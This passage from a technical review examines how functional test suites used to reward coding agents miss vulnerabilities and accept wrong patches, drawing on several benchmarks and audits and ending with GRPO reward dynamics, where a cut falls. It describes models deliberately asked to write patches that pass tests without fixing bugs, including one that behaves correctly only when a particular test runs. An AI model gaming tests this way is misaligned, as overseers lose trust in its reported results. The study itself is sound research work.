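Iranmanesh and colleagues describe such a case in plexus-utils, a Java library that can unpack archives. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the full path of each file began with the path of that folder. This stopped the reported attack, but the check compared the paths character by character, so it treated a folder called `target_EVIL` as part of `target`. The developers corrected the check more than nine years later. Until then, code with this flaw would have passed both a test that replayed the reported attack and a comparison with the official fix.

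Iranmanesh and colleagues looked for gaps like this by having one AI agent repair a program and another attack the repaired version. They tried this on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different working exploit for the same vulnerability after the patch had blocked the first one. When the attacking agent finds no new exploit, this shows only that a search with a limited budget failed.

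## What share of vulnerabilities do ordinary functional tests detect?

Most of the tests used to reward coding agents are functional tests, which check whether the requested feature works and don't try to attack the code. Such a test can still expose a vulnerability by accident. If a program puts customers' names straight into a database command, a test with the name O'Brien may fail because the apostrophe breaks the command, and the same mistake would let an attacker insert their own commands. If functional tests caught most vulnerabilities this way, passing them would be decent evidence that the code is secure.

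### The detection fraction and the figure that benchmarks report

A vulnerability should count as detected only if it causes a functional test to fail. If a program with a security hole also sorts a list wrongly, a test that fails because of the sorting has not detected the hole.

Security benchmarks for coding agents usually report the share of solutions passing the functional tests that are vulnerable, rather than the share of vulnerabilities that functional tests detect. If 1,000 solutions pass and 800 of them are vulnerable, the reported figure is 80%. The share detected also depends on how many other vulnerable solutions the tests rejected because of their flaw.

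| | Weak suite | Strong suite |
|---|---|---|
| Secure solutions that pass | 200 | 200 |
| Vulnerable solutions that pass | 800 | 800 |
| Vulnerable solutions rejected because of the flaw | 89 | 1,867 |
| Share of passing solutions that are vulnerable | 80% | 80% |
| Detection fraction | 89/889 = 10% | 1,867/2,667 = 70% |

The reported figure is the same because the agent tested with the strong suite wrote vulnerable code more often. Excluding solutions that failed for other reasons, 93% of its solutions had the flaw before testing, compared with 82% for the other agent.

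More generally, suppose an agent writes V vulnerable solutions for every secure one, and the suite detects a fraction d of the vulnerable ones. Then V(1 − d) vulnerable solutions pass for every secure one. If a reported 80% of passing solutions are vulnerable, then V(1 − d) = 4. Any d below 100% is consistent with this figure, provided V = 4/(1 − d).

### How SusVibes builds and grades its tasks

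In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the SusVibes benchmark of 186 feature requests. They started with more than 20,000 commits (recorded changes to a project) that fixed known vulnerabilities, kept the fixes to Python projects that also changed the tests, and turned these into tasks as follows.

1. Separate the fix into changes to the program and changes to the tests. The tests that came with the fix become the security suite, and the tests from before the fix become the functional suite.
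2. Go back to the version just before the fix, which contains the vulnerable feature.
3. Have an AI agent delete the feature, and have another write a request that describes what it should do without mentioning security.
4. Have a further agent check that the request covers every line of the secure implementation. If it doesn't, delete more code and write a new request.
5. Run both suites on three versions of the project, and keep the task only if the results match this table.

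| Version of the project | Functional suite | Security suite |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Must fail | Must fail |
| Original, vulnerable feature | Must pass | Must fail |
| Repaired feature | Must pass | Must pass |

People then reviewed all the security tests and rewrote those that might reject a secure solution only because it differed from the official fix. The finished tasks cover 79 types of weakness and have an average of 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests each.

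Zhao and colleagues tried four models in three kinds of agent software. Claude 4 Sonnet in the program SWE-agent had the most functional success. It passed the functional suite in 57.0% of tasks, but passed both suites in only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. Across all 12 combinations of model and software, this share ranged from 59% to 86%. (An earlier version of the benchmark had 200 tasks and gave slightly different figures.)

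The agents had already received a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger instructions with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent.

| Instruction | Passed functional suite | Passed both suites | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79.3% |
| First choose the likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71.0% |
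| Avoid the named type of weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 72.7% |

Even naming the weakness for the agent added only about six secure solutions across the 186 tasks. When the agent had to identify the weakness itself, it picked about seven types per task and still often missed the right one.

One of the insecure solutions shows how functional tests can miss a flaw. The agent had to write `verify_password` for Django. When an account has no usable password, the secure version does extra work so that the reply takes about as long as usual, but the agent's version returned immediately. Both versions correctly refuse the login, but an attacker who measures the response time of the agent's version can learn which usernames exist.

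### Why the benchmark cannot supply the detection fraction

In SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues keep a task only if the original vulnerable code passes the functional suite, so the suites detect none of the 186 vulnerabilities in that code. This rule makes sense for comparing agents because it keeps the functional score separate from the security score, but it also excludes the flaws that functional tests are best at catching.

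An agent may write the same type of flaw in a different form that fails the functional tests. The share of vulnerabilities detected in agents' solutions can therefore be above zero, but the selection still makes it a poor estimate for vulnerabilities in general.

Benchmarks that choose their tasks differently often have a similar problem. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) runs each program to test both its functionality and its security. Its 119 short tasks, in five programming languages, are designed around types of weakness. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), each task comes with an example solution that passes the functional tests but fails the security test. The functional tests therefore miss at least one vulnerable program per task by design.

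Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, criticize SusVibes for starting from the version just before the repair, because the programmer usually introduced the flaw earlier, perhaps while working on a different request. They traced 105 memory flaws in C and C++ projects to the commits that introduced them, and gave agents the same task the programmer had. Their functional check runs the project's tests, an average of 434 per task, and requires the agent's code to produce the same results as the programmer's. Since the programmer's code contains the vulnerability, the check necessarily accepts at least one vulnerable program.

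The best combination in that experiment, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct code in 46.7% of tasks and code that was both correct and secure in 23.8%. Some of the correct solutions were counted as insecure only because a static analysis tool, which looks for suspicious patterns without running the program, had flagged them. About half of the tool's warnings that the researchers checked by hand were false alarms.

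In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to build 28 kinds of web application, such as a forum and a calculator, in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. They wrote functional tests by hand, and security experts developed attacks that could be tried on any implementation. They did not require each task to have a vulnerable program that passes the functional tests. The attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that passed those tests. The models date from early 2025, and the best passed the functional tests in only about 60% of tasks.

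In the calculator task, an easy way to calculate `2+3*4` from text is to run the text as a program. This gives the right answer for every sum, but it also runs any code an attacker sends. Other attacks in BaxBench search the application's database for unencrypted passwords, which an ordinary test of the application's replies would not reveal.

BaxBench selects its tasks differently, but its main score still counts only programs that pass the functional tests. That score doesn't show how many vulnerable programs those tests rejected, or why.

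### Have newer models closed the gap?

Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 32 models from seven families on CWEval, with 100 attempts at each task. They measured the gap between the share of programs that pass the functional tests and the share that pass both the functional and security tests. For a single attempt, the gap fell from 0.30 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's models improved at both functionality and security, so their gap barely changed and was still 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model passed the functional tests 94% of the time, so about 30% of its working programs were insecure.

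Every model family narrowed the gap on at least one measure, but none closed it. Almost every model still did poorly at preventing log injection, in which an attacker puts a line break in a message to forge an entry in the program's log. CWEval is older than most of the models, so its tasks may have been in their training data, which may explain some of the improvement.

Models have made much less progress on larger tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) turns 150 vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven languages. For each vulnerability, the agent has to write a missing function in one task, whole files in another, and a larger part of the project in the third. Six models from 2026 passed the functional tests in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but none passed both the functional and security tests in more than 25.1%. Between 72% and 82% of the solutions that passed the functional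 tests were vulnerable.

On SusVibes, Wang and colleagues found that 84.4% of GPT 5.6 Sol's solutions were functional and 21.5% were both functional and secure, so about 75% of its working solutions were insecure. Its functional success rate was 27 percentage points higher than that of Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, but its rate of functional and secure solutions was only 10 points higher. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may have run the agents differently.

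Lagonsin (2026) reports similar results in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, which covers a study funded by Checkmarx, a company that sells application security products. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved 83% to 95% of tasks from SusVibes and another benchmark, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to test for. Checkmarx has a commercial interest in such results, though it said that it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. The other studies support a similar conclusion on their own.

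The gap has therefore narrowed for short functions, by more than half in OpenAI's case, but not much for work inside real projects. The reported share also depends on the code the agent writes, so neither trend is evidence that functional tests have become better or worse at detecting vulnerabilities.

Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking the agent to make its code secure. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that passed both the functional and security suites rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that passed the functional suites fell only from 89.1% to 87.6%. The vulnerable share of its working solutions therefore dropped from 72% to 47%, even though the functional suites were the same.

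### An upper limit from the rejected solutions

Wu and colleagues also report results for solutions that failed the functional tests, which puts an upper limit on the share of vulnerabilities these tests detect. Across the six models, 2,079 solutions failed the security tests. The functional tests accepted 1,773 of these and rejected 306, or 14.7%. Some of the 306 failed for reasons unrelated to the vulnerability, so the share rejected because of it must be lower.

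In one task, the agent had to write a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive of YAML files. In its default mode, the YAML reader lets a file create almost any object in the program, which an attacker can use to write files on the server. Kimi K3 used that mode. Its code passed 33 checks that the model had written itself and all 14 functional tests, but failed all four security tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the same mistake, but its code also called a method that doesn't exist, so it did not compile and the functional tests rejected it without detecting the vulnerability.

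Another 40 solutions failed the functional suite but passed the security suite, perhaps because some were too broken to attack. Even if all 40 were vulnerable and failed the functional suite for that reason, the limit would rise only to 16.3%.

The limit also varies between models, from 8% for Kimi K3 to 31% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the same tasks and suites. DeepSeek's solutions failed the functional tests much more often, so ordinary bugs probably explain much of the difference. Researchers could check this by repairing only the security flaw in each rejected solution and rerunning the functional suite. If the repaired version passed, the flaw had caused the failure.

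These limits do not apply to vulnerabilities or functional suites in general. Like SusVibes, the benchmark includes a vulnerability only if the original vulnerable code passes the functional suite. Wu and colleagues also favored repairs that changed many lines and files. Security experts wrote the functional suites, of about 11 tests each, with help from an AI agent, so these suites may catch less than a mature project's tests.

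### Vulnerabilities that never become public

Studies that start from publicly disclosed vulnerabilities have a further bias, even if they don't run any functional tests when choosing their cases. If a test exposes a flaw during development, the programmer usually fixes it before anyone else sees the code, so the flaw never enters a vulnerability database. The databases therefore contain mostly flaws that the project's earlier tests missed.

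Suppose programmers write 1,000 vulnerable drafts, and their functional tests catch 400 of them. The programmers repair those and release the other 600. Later, researchers disclose 100 of the released flaws. Anyone who runs the original tests on those 100 will measure a detection rate of 0%, although the tests caught 40% of the vulnerable drafts.

The same bias affects studies of vulnerability repair and helps explain why nearly all the patches Le, Shi and Xing examined passed the existing regression tests.

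Other biases can work in the opposite direction. The remaining 500 released flaws in the example are also missing from the database, perhaps because they are unusually hard to notice. SusVibes excludes repairs that did not change the tests, so it probably underrepresents hard-to-test flaws. SecureVibeBench includes only flaws that an attack can reliably demonstrate. The direction of the overall bias therefore depends on how many flaws each filter removes.

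A fair estimate would need the drafts that programmers and agents wrote before running any tests, including those they later repaired. Researchers would have to look for vulnerabilities in every draft and then run the ordinary test suite on each one. Drafts are easier to collect from agents than from people, because the software that runs agents can save every version of the code.

### How often do projects contain security tests?

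Functional suites would detect more vulnerabilities if developers routinely included attacks in them, but evidence from Java projects suggests that they seldom do. *A Match Made in Heaven?* (Iannone, Bui and Scandariato, 2025) studied tests that fail when a particular known vulnerability is present. One such test, for the wiki software JSPWiki, sends a specially made request and checks that the server still chooses the main wiki page. The test fails on the vulnerable version, which uses a path taken from the request instead.

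Iannone and colleagues used Vul4J, a collection of vulnerabilities that researchers had reproduced with tests. Its 51 projects contained 108 tests that exposed a known vulnerability and 39,542 others, a ratio of about one test in 370. Some of the others may also check security, since nobody confirmed that they don't. Typical projects may well have fewer tests that expose a vulnerability, because projects are in the collection only if they have at least one, and the tests were counted in versions where the developers had already fixed the vulnerability.

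Building Vul4J also showed how hard such tests are to find. Its creators examined 899 vulnerabilities but reproduced only 79. The other 820 did not necessarily lack a test, because in many cases the old projects would no longer build.

To avoid building the projects, Iannone and colleagues trained language models to recognize security tests from their code. They applied this system, VuTeCo, to 427 other Java projects with 1,238 known vulnerabilities. After checking its suggestions, they confirmed 224 security-related tests, and 35 tests that matched 29 of the vulnerabilities (2.3%).

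The real number is probably higher. Judging by its scores on examples with known answers, VuTeCo finds only about half of the security tests and about 42% of the correct matches. If it missed matches at the same rate in the larger search, about one vulnerability in 18 would have a test. But developers already knew about these vulnerabilities, and they often write a test only when they repair the flaw, so the share that had a test beforehand must be smaller.

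This evidence covers only Java unit tests. Some projects check security in other ways, such as fuzzing or hiring people to attack the finished system. But training pipelines usually take their tests from the project's own suite, so those checks do not affect the reward.

### Which kinds of flaw can functional tests detect?

None of these studies gives an unbiased estimate of the overall share of vulnerabilities that functional tests detect, and no other source appears to give one. The share also varies greatly by type of vulnerability. A functional test detects a flaw only if an ordinary input triggers it and the effect makes the test fail. A crash is far more likely to do that than a slight difference in timing.

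The results of Wu and colleagues make it possible to calculate a rough upper limit for several types. Let F be the share of solutions that pass the functional suite, and B the share that pass both suites. The functional suite cannot have rejected more than 1 − F of the solutions because of their vulnerability, and it accepted F − B that were vulnerable. The detection fraction is therefore at most

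(1 − F) / ((1 − F) + (F − B)) = (1 − F) / (1 − B).

For path traversal, F was 88.0% and B was 23.1%, so the upper limit is 12.0/76.9, or about 16%. This counts every functional failure as a detected vulnerability, which is a very generous assumption.

| Type of flaw | Can ordinary functional tests detect it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crash from a memory error | Sometimes, if normal input triggers the crash | At most 34% for memory flaws in the tasks of Wu and colleagues |
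| Injection | Seldom, because normal text rarely contains the necessary characters | At most 18% in the same tasks |
| Path traversal | Seldom, because honest requests stay inside the permitted folder | At most 16% in the same tasks |
| Missing authorization | Seldom, unless a test expects the program to refuse someone | At most 10% for access-control flaws in the same tasks |
| Race between two actions | Almost never, because most tests perform one action at a time | Reasoning only |
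| Timing leak | Cannot, if the tests check only the answers | Reasoning, and the Django example from Zhao and colleagues |

Functional tests can miss even a crash if none of them includes the input that triggers it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code for libheif, a library that reads image files. The code took the first item from a list without checking whether the list was empty. Ordinary images worked and all the functional tests passed, but the program crashed on every malformed image in the security suite.

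Whether a functional test detects an injection flaw can depend on which ordinary input it uses. The apostrophe in O'Brien can expose a badly built database command that works with the name Smith. Another task involved a service that connects storage folders by running a system command. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 inserted the folder names into a line of text that the system interprets as a command. This worked in all the functional tests, but a folder name containing a semicolon could add a second command. The other four models passed the names separately, which prevented the attack and gave the same results in the functional tests.

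A task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, closely resembles `read_upload`. The server had to fetch a file from an address supplied by the user. GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests. It would read any file on the server that the program could access. The agent had also tested its code, but only with files inside the permitted folder.

The limit is least likely to apply to other projects when the vulnerability is missing authorization. If a company's requirements include the rule that customers may see only their own invoices, a programmer may well write a functional test in which one customer requests another's invoice and gets an error, and that test also checks security. The benchmark tasks deliberately leave such rules out of the request. Only one of the 150 vulnerabilities is classified specifically as missing authorization, and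 the 10% figure comes from the broader group of 24 access-control flaws.

There is no comparable figure for race conditions. Wu and colleagues listed them among the priority weaknesses for Go, C and C++, but none of the 150 vulnerabilities they selected was a race condition. These may be especially hard to include in this kind of benchmark because the security test has to fail on the vulnerable code, and an attack that depends on exact timing may succeed in one run and fail in the next.

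## How often do the suites used in training accept wrong code?

Programmers write functional test suites to catch code that doesn't do what the user requested, not to look for attacks. Several audits from 2025 and 2026 measured how often the suites miss even these ordinary errors, in both benchmarks and agent training data.

### How an audit works

An audit of this kind has three steps.

1. Obtain a patch that passes the suite. It can come from a model told to cheat, from a public leaderboard, or from training data.
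2. Run the patched program beside a copy with the reference patch, on inputs that the suite does not include.
3. If the two programs behave differently, decide whether the difference is an error.

The last step is the hardest because a patch can differ from the reference and still be correct. For example, a secure `read_upload` might raise a different error. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng et al., 2026) therefore treats a difference from the reference as a reason to examine the patch further, not as proof that it is wrong. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) cites an earlier audit in which reviewers could confirm that only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined were wrong. For most of the others, they could not determine whether the patch was correct.

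### Asking a model to cheat

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (June 2026, substantially revised by November), Rajan tested how easily a model could pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problems. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 received the bug report, the tests that a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. Rajan asked it for up to three patches that would pass the tests but leave the problem unsolved.

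Of its 127 patches, 25 passed, on 14 tasks. Five of these were the reference patch with trivial changes or none, which left 20 patches on 11 tasks. Another model then wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs per task. Eighteen of the 20 patches behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. Each of the 11 tasks had at least one such patch, so the rate was 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%.

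Some of the cheats were crude. One patch was supposed to handle a block of binary data, but returned the text `memoryview` whatever the data was. Another behaved correctly only if it detected that one of two particular tests was running.

Rajan repeated the experiment three times with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks, an average of 57.8%. The tests had not changed, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the suite. A still stronger attacker might well succeed on more tasks. The attacker's information also matters, since Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on only 32.0% of tasks without the excerpt from the reference patch.

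These rates also depend on what counts as wrong. If a patch counts as wrong only when it differs from the reference on an input that the bug report mentions, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt.

The comparison with the reference was essential. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference patch, 31% of its passing "cheats" were the reference fix itself, perhaps because the model had memorized it or because the shortest passing patch is often the real fix. The first version of the audit lacked this check, and its rate for Sonnet 4, 28.6%, was too high because it included three tasks that the model had actually solved.

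If weak tests inflate scores, models should do better on tasks whose tests accept cheats. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, models passed the 28 tasks from the first Sonnet 5.5 run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But Rajan found that most of this gap arose because these tasks were easier to pass with or without cheating. After accounting for that, Rajan still found modest evidence that weak tests raise scores.

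### What the rewarded patches contain

An attacker shows what wrong code a suite would accept, but an agent in training usually can't see the tests and may never try to cheat. Rajan therefore also examined patches that had been selected as training data because they passed the tests. SWE-smith, a project that creates tasks by inserting bugs into working code, released 5,016 recordings of agents at work, which its developers used to fine-tune a model. They kept only recordings in which the final patch passed the tests, so the tests functioned as a reward.

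Rajan compared patches with the reference for 873 tasks, leaving out those whose text already matched it.

| Result | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the reference on at least one input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on a case that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| A model judged the difference to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Of the 169 patches that differed on a described case, the reviewing model classified 91 as harmless, often because only the order or format of the output had changed, and left 18 undecided. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the written request more closely than the reference did. A second model reviewed the same patches without access to the first verdicts. Both models classified 56 patches as wrong (6.4%), and at least one classified 92 as wrong (10.5%).

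In R2E-Gym, a second public training set, 16.7% of 485 patches differed on a described case, and the first reviewing model judged 5.4% wrong. In a sample of 384 patches from Open-SWE-Traces, which NVIDIA released in October 2026, nine (2.3%) were judged wrong. For two of those nine, the tests checked only unrelated changes from the same pull request, so an agent could ignore the bug report and still earn the full reward.

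No person labeled any of the training patches, which is the main weakness of these figures. Models from a single family wrote the scripts and did all the reviews, so they may miss the same errors. The SWE-smith patches came from 12 repositories that Rajan did not choose at random. A script that tries only a few inputs can also miss a difference between a patch and the reference. Rajan later extended the search to the rest of the SWE-smith data and found 324 wrong fixes in total. For 290 of them, there is now a test that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. The test proves that the two programs behave differently, but only a model has judged whether the difference is an error.

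Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found a much higher rate in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for reinforcement learning. They had a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each of 512 tasks eight times, which produced 1,854 different patches that passed the tests. They counted a patch as wrong if two larger models both called it incorrect and a script showed that it changed behavior that the reference patch did not change. By this rule, 26.1% were wrong, and another 37.3% remained undetermined. One wrong patch, for the data library pandas, ignored an option called `into` but passed every test.

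Two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong in the audit. One agreed that 10 were wrong and the other agreed on 12, which suggests that the 26.1% includes some acceptable patches. But the rule catches only patches that break something new, so it misses those that fix only part of the original bug.

A suite that accepts a wrong program will also accept it every time it appears, so repeated attempts during training do not average the error out (Zhang 2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*).

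### Rewarded patches that weakened security

Some of the wrong fixes that Rajan found were also security flaws. One SWE-smith patch changed the part of a server that issues access tokens under OAuth, a protocol that lets one application act on a user's behalf in another. The patch removed the checks that requests use an encrypted connection (HTTPS) and a permitted signing method. Applications that already met both requirements would work as before, but the server would now also send tokens over unencrypted connections, where someone else on the network could read them.

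In R2E-Gym, a rewarded patch set a browser cookie for every subdomain of a website, even though the option `wild_domain=False` is meant to prevent this. If such a cookie kept users logged in to `accounts.example.com`, their browsers would also send it to `forum.example.com`. Whoever controlled the forum could then use the cookie to log in as them.

Rajan's attacking model wrote similarly flawed code for a task in SWE-bench Pro V2, a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro. The task involved a security option called `--untrusted-args`, and the model's patch rejected only the two arguments that the tests tried.

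The audit could find the two rewarded flaws because the reference patch had the protection and the issue described the relevant case. It would probably miss the path traversal in `read_upload`. If the request did not mention files outside the folder, the different response to `../settings.ini` would count toward the 60.7% but would never reach the reviewers. If the reference patch had the same flaw, the audit would find no difference between the two programs. The 6.9% therefore does not estimate how many rewarded patches are insecure.

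### Writing stronger tests for the benchmarks

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the model GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. One task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test had values missing from both variables. A patch that passed it raised an error on a new test, which had values missing from only one variable.

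When an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were at fault. They found weak tests in 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 28.4% of the patches that had passed the original tests in Lite (170 of 599) and 15.7% in Verified (92 of 584).

The program that reads the test logs also made frequent mistakes, for example when a result spread over two lines. A corrected version exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that the benchmark had recorded as passes. The software around the tests can therefore cause a false accept even if the tests are good.

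SWE-ABS has a model write wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and then write new tests that reject them. Yu and colleagues applied it to 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail if the password were stored as a number. The researchers examined 100 rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

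Li and colleagues also started from altered versions of the reference patch. For 77% of the 500 Verified tasks, at least one altered version passed all the original tests. Like the results of Rajan's attacks, this figure shows what the tests allow, but agents might never write those versions. With the new tests, the success rates of the ten best agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

TestJack, the system built by Yao and colleagues, tailors its tests to each passing solution. An AI agent breaks the request into separate requirements, looks for one that the solution might violate, and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and a second agent agrees that the request requires the behavior. If a requirement is only implied and most models overlook it, Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to the request and do not count the solution as wrong.

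This method rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions by recent models, or 34.4%. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, although the SWE-Marathon figure comes from only 28 solutions to two tasks. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote the tests by hand to judge solutions by their behavior.

### Why these percentages cannot be averaged

Each audit measures a share of something different.

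| Audit | What it examined | What counted as a failure of the suite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, attacks | 49 tasks | A model could write a passing patch that behaves differently from the reference | 22.4% or 57.8% |
| Rajan, SWE-smith | 873 rewarded patches | A model judged the patch wrong on a case that the issue describes | 6.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854 passing patches from a small model | The patch broke something, and two models called it incorrect | 26.1% |
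| Yu and colleagues (UTBoost) | 584 passing patches on 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | The patch failed a new test | 15.7% |
| Yu and colleagues (SWE-ABS) | 11,041 passing patches on all Verified tasks | The patch failed a new test | 19.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | 4,487 passing solutions from five benchmarks | The solution failed a new test of something the request requires | 34.4% |

The result can depend heavily on which tasks are included. UTBoost's 15.7% covers only tasks already known to have weak tests. When SWE-ABS ran UTBoost's tests on its own 11,041 patches from all the tasks, the tests rejected 105, or about 1%.

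The rule for deciding what counts as an error matters just as much. Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE and found that 542 of them, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models independently called 47 of these wrong, and a stricter review confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of the 1,344, which Rajan describes as a lower bound. TestJack's figure for the same benchmark is 43.5%. The two audits examined solutions from different models on different versions of the benchmark, but much of the gap may come from how they judged the differences in behavior.

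Even the 34.4% depends on the mixture of benchmarks, because 63% of the solutions and 80% of the rejected ones came from DeepSWE. To learn how often a particular training suite accepts wrong code, a developer would have to audit that suite using patches from the model being trained.

### When stronger tests reject correct code

Adding tests can also increase false rejects. SWE-ABS inspected its new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks demanded details specific to the reference patch. It corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 tasks instead would have reduced the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683.

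Test suites can reject correct code even before anyone strengthens them. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it tried to exclude tasks with over-specific tests, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One suite imported a new function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the request, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the request did not describe. One request described a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests came from a pull request that fixed three problems.

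OpenAI audited only tasks that models had struggled with, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500, but the unaudited tasks could contain more faults.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher gave a figure of 4.1%. Both reviews covered only tasks that an automated filter had flagged. They also judged each task as a whole and did not try to write a wrong patch that would pass the tests, which may help explain why their figures are far below the 77% that Li and colleagues reported.

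Zhang and colleagues measured false rejects in SWE-Gym. Two models looked for tests that might reject a correct fix, then wrote such a fix and ran the tests on it. In 55% of 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected an alternative fix that a model considered a reasonable reading of the request. In a sample of 512 tasks, this happened in 74% of the tasks that Qwen3.5-9B never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. So the tests are often at fault when an agent always fails a task.

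Sometimes the best fix is to change the request. Zhang and colleagues added missing requirements to the text of some tasks, and in one case a single added sentence raised the model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. The same fix could work for security. If a suite tests that `read_upload` raises a `FileNotFoundError` for outside paths, the request can include that requirement. Otherwise, an agent could fail for raising a different error when it had no way to know which one the suite expected.

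Language models that write new tests also make plain mistakes. When Rajan asked one to write tests that would block the successful cheats, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. One test checked that Django's `escape` function turns codes into characters, when it does the opposite. Another model judged the new tests without first running them on the reference patch and reported that they had repaired seven of eight weak tasks, but running them confirmed only one repair.

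Running each new test on the reference patch easily removes these mistakes, but it can't remove tests that require some accidental detail of that patch, since the reference always passes them. Li and colleagues therefore also rewrote the reference in ways that preserve its behavior, such as renaming variables, and discarded any test that then failed. This removes tests that depend on how the code is written, but not a test that requires the exact wording of an error message, because the rewritten code produces the same message. They used a language model to look for tests of that kind.

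Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the reference check also discards valid tests of anything the reference gets wrong. If the reference is vulnerable, these include tests that would expose its security flaws.

Guarding more strictly against rejecting correct code also lets more wrong code through. Zhang and colleagues created new tests from the SWE-Gym patches they had confirmed as wrong. They kept a test only if it passed on the reference and on every patch they had not confirmed as wrong, which kept the tests from rejecting the many patches whose correctness was undetermined. The remaining 493 tests caught only about a quarter of the confirmed wrong patches.

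## What does reinforcement learning do with flaws the tests cannot see?

A false accept during training can change the model, while one in a benchmark only raises a score. The agent receives the full reward for the wrong or insecure program, and the training method may then make similar programs more likely, depending on how the other attempts at the same task scored.

### The objective and the update

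Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, describe a system for training coding agents that tries to maximize the expected reward:

R(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is a task, y is an attempt at it by a model with parameters θ, and r is 1 if the attempt passes the tests and 0 otherwise. E is the average over tasks and attempts. Researchers call the model in training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over the programs it might write. Given the request for `read_upload`, a policy might write a secure version half the time and an insecure version the other half. Two policies that pass the tests equally often have the same expected reward, even if one never writes a path traversal vulnerability and the other always does.

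A common method for comparing a group of attempts at the same task is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each attempt an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the steps in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, also describes variants of this formula. One leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and another skips groups in which every attempt has the same reward.

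Suppose the model makes eight attempts at `read_upload`, four secure and four insecure, and the suite consists of the three original tests. If all eight pass, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about security from this group.

### How one strict check can favor insecure code

Now suppose that one of the secure attempts looks like this.

```python
def read_upload(name):
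    if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Za-z0-9._-]+", name):
        raise FileNotFoundError(name)
    with open(os.path.join(UPLOADS, name), "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

The function accepts only names made of unaccented letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens. It rejects any name containing a slash, so the path traversal fails. But it also rejects `my notes.txt`, because of the space, and one of the three tests reads that file. This attempt therefore earns 0 and the other seven earn 1. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.331.

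| Attempts | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
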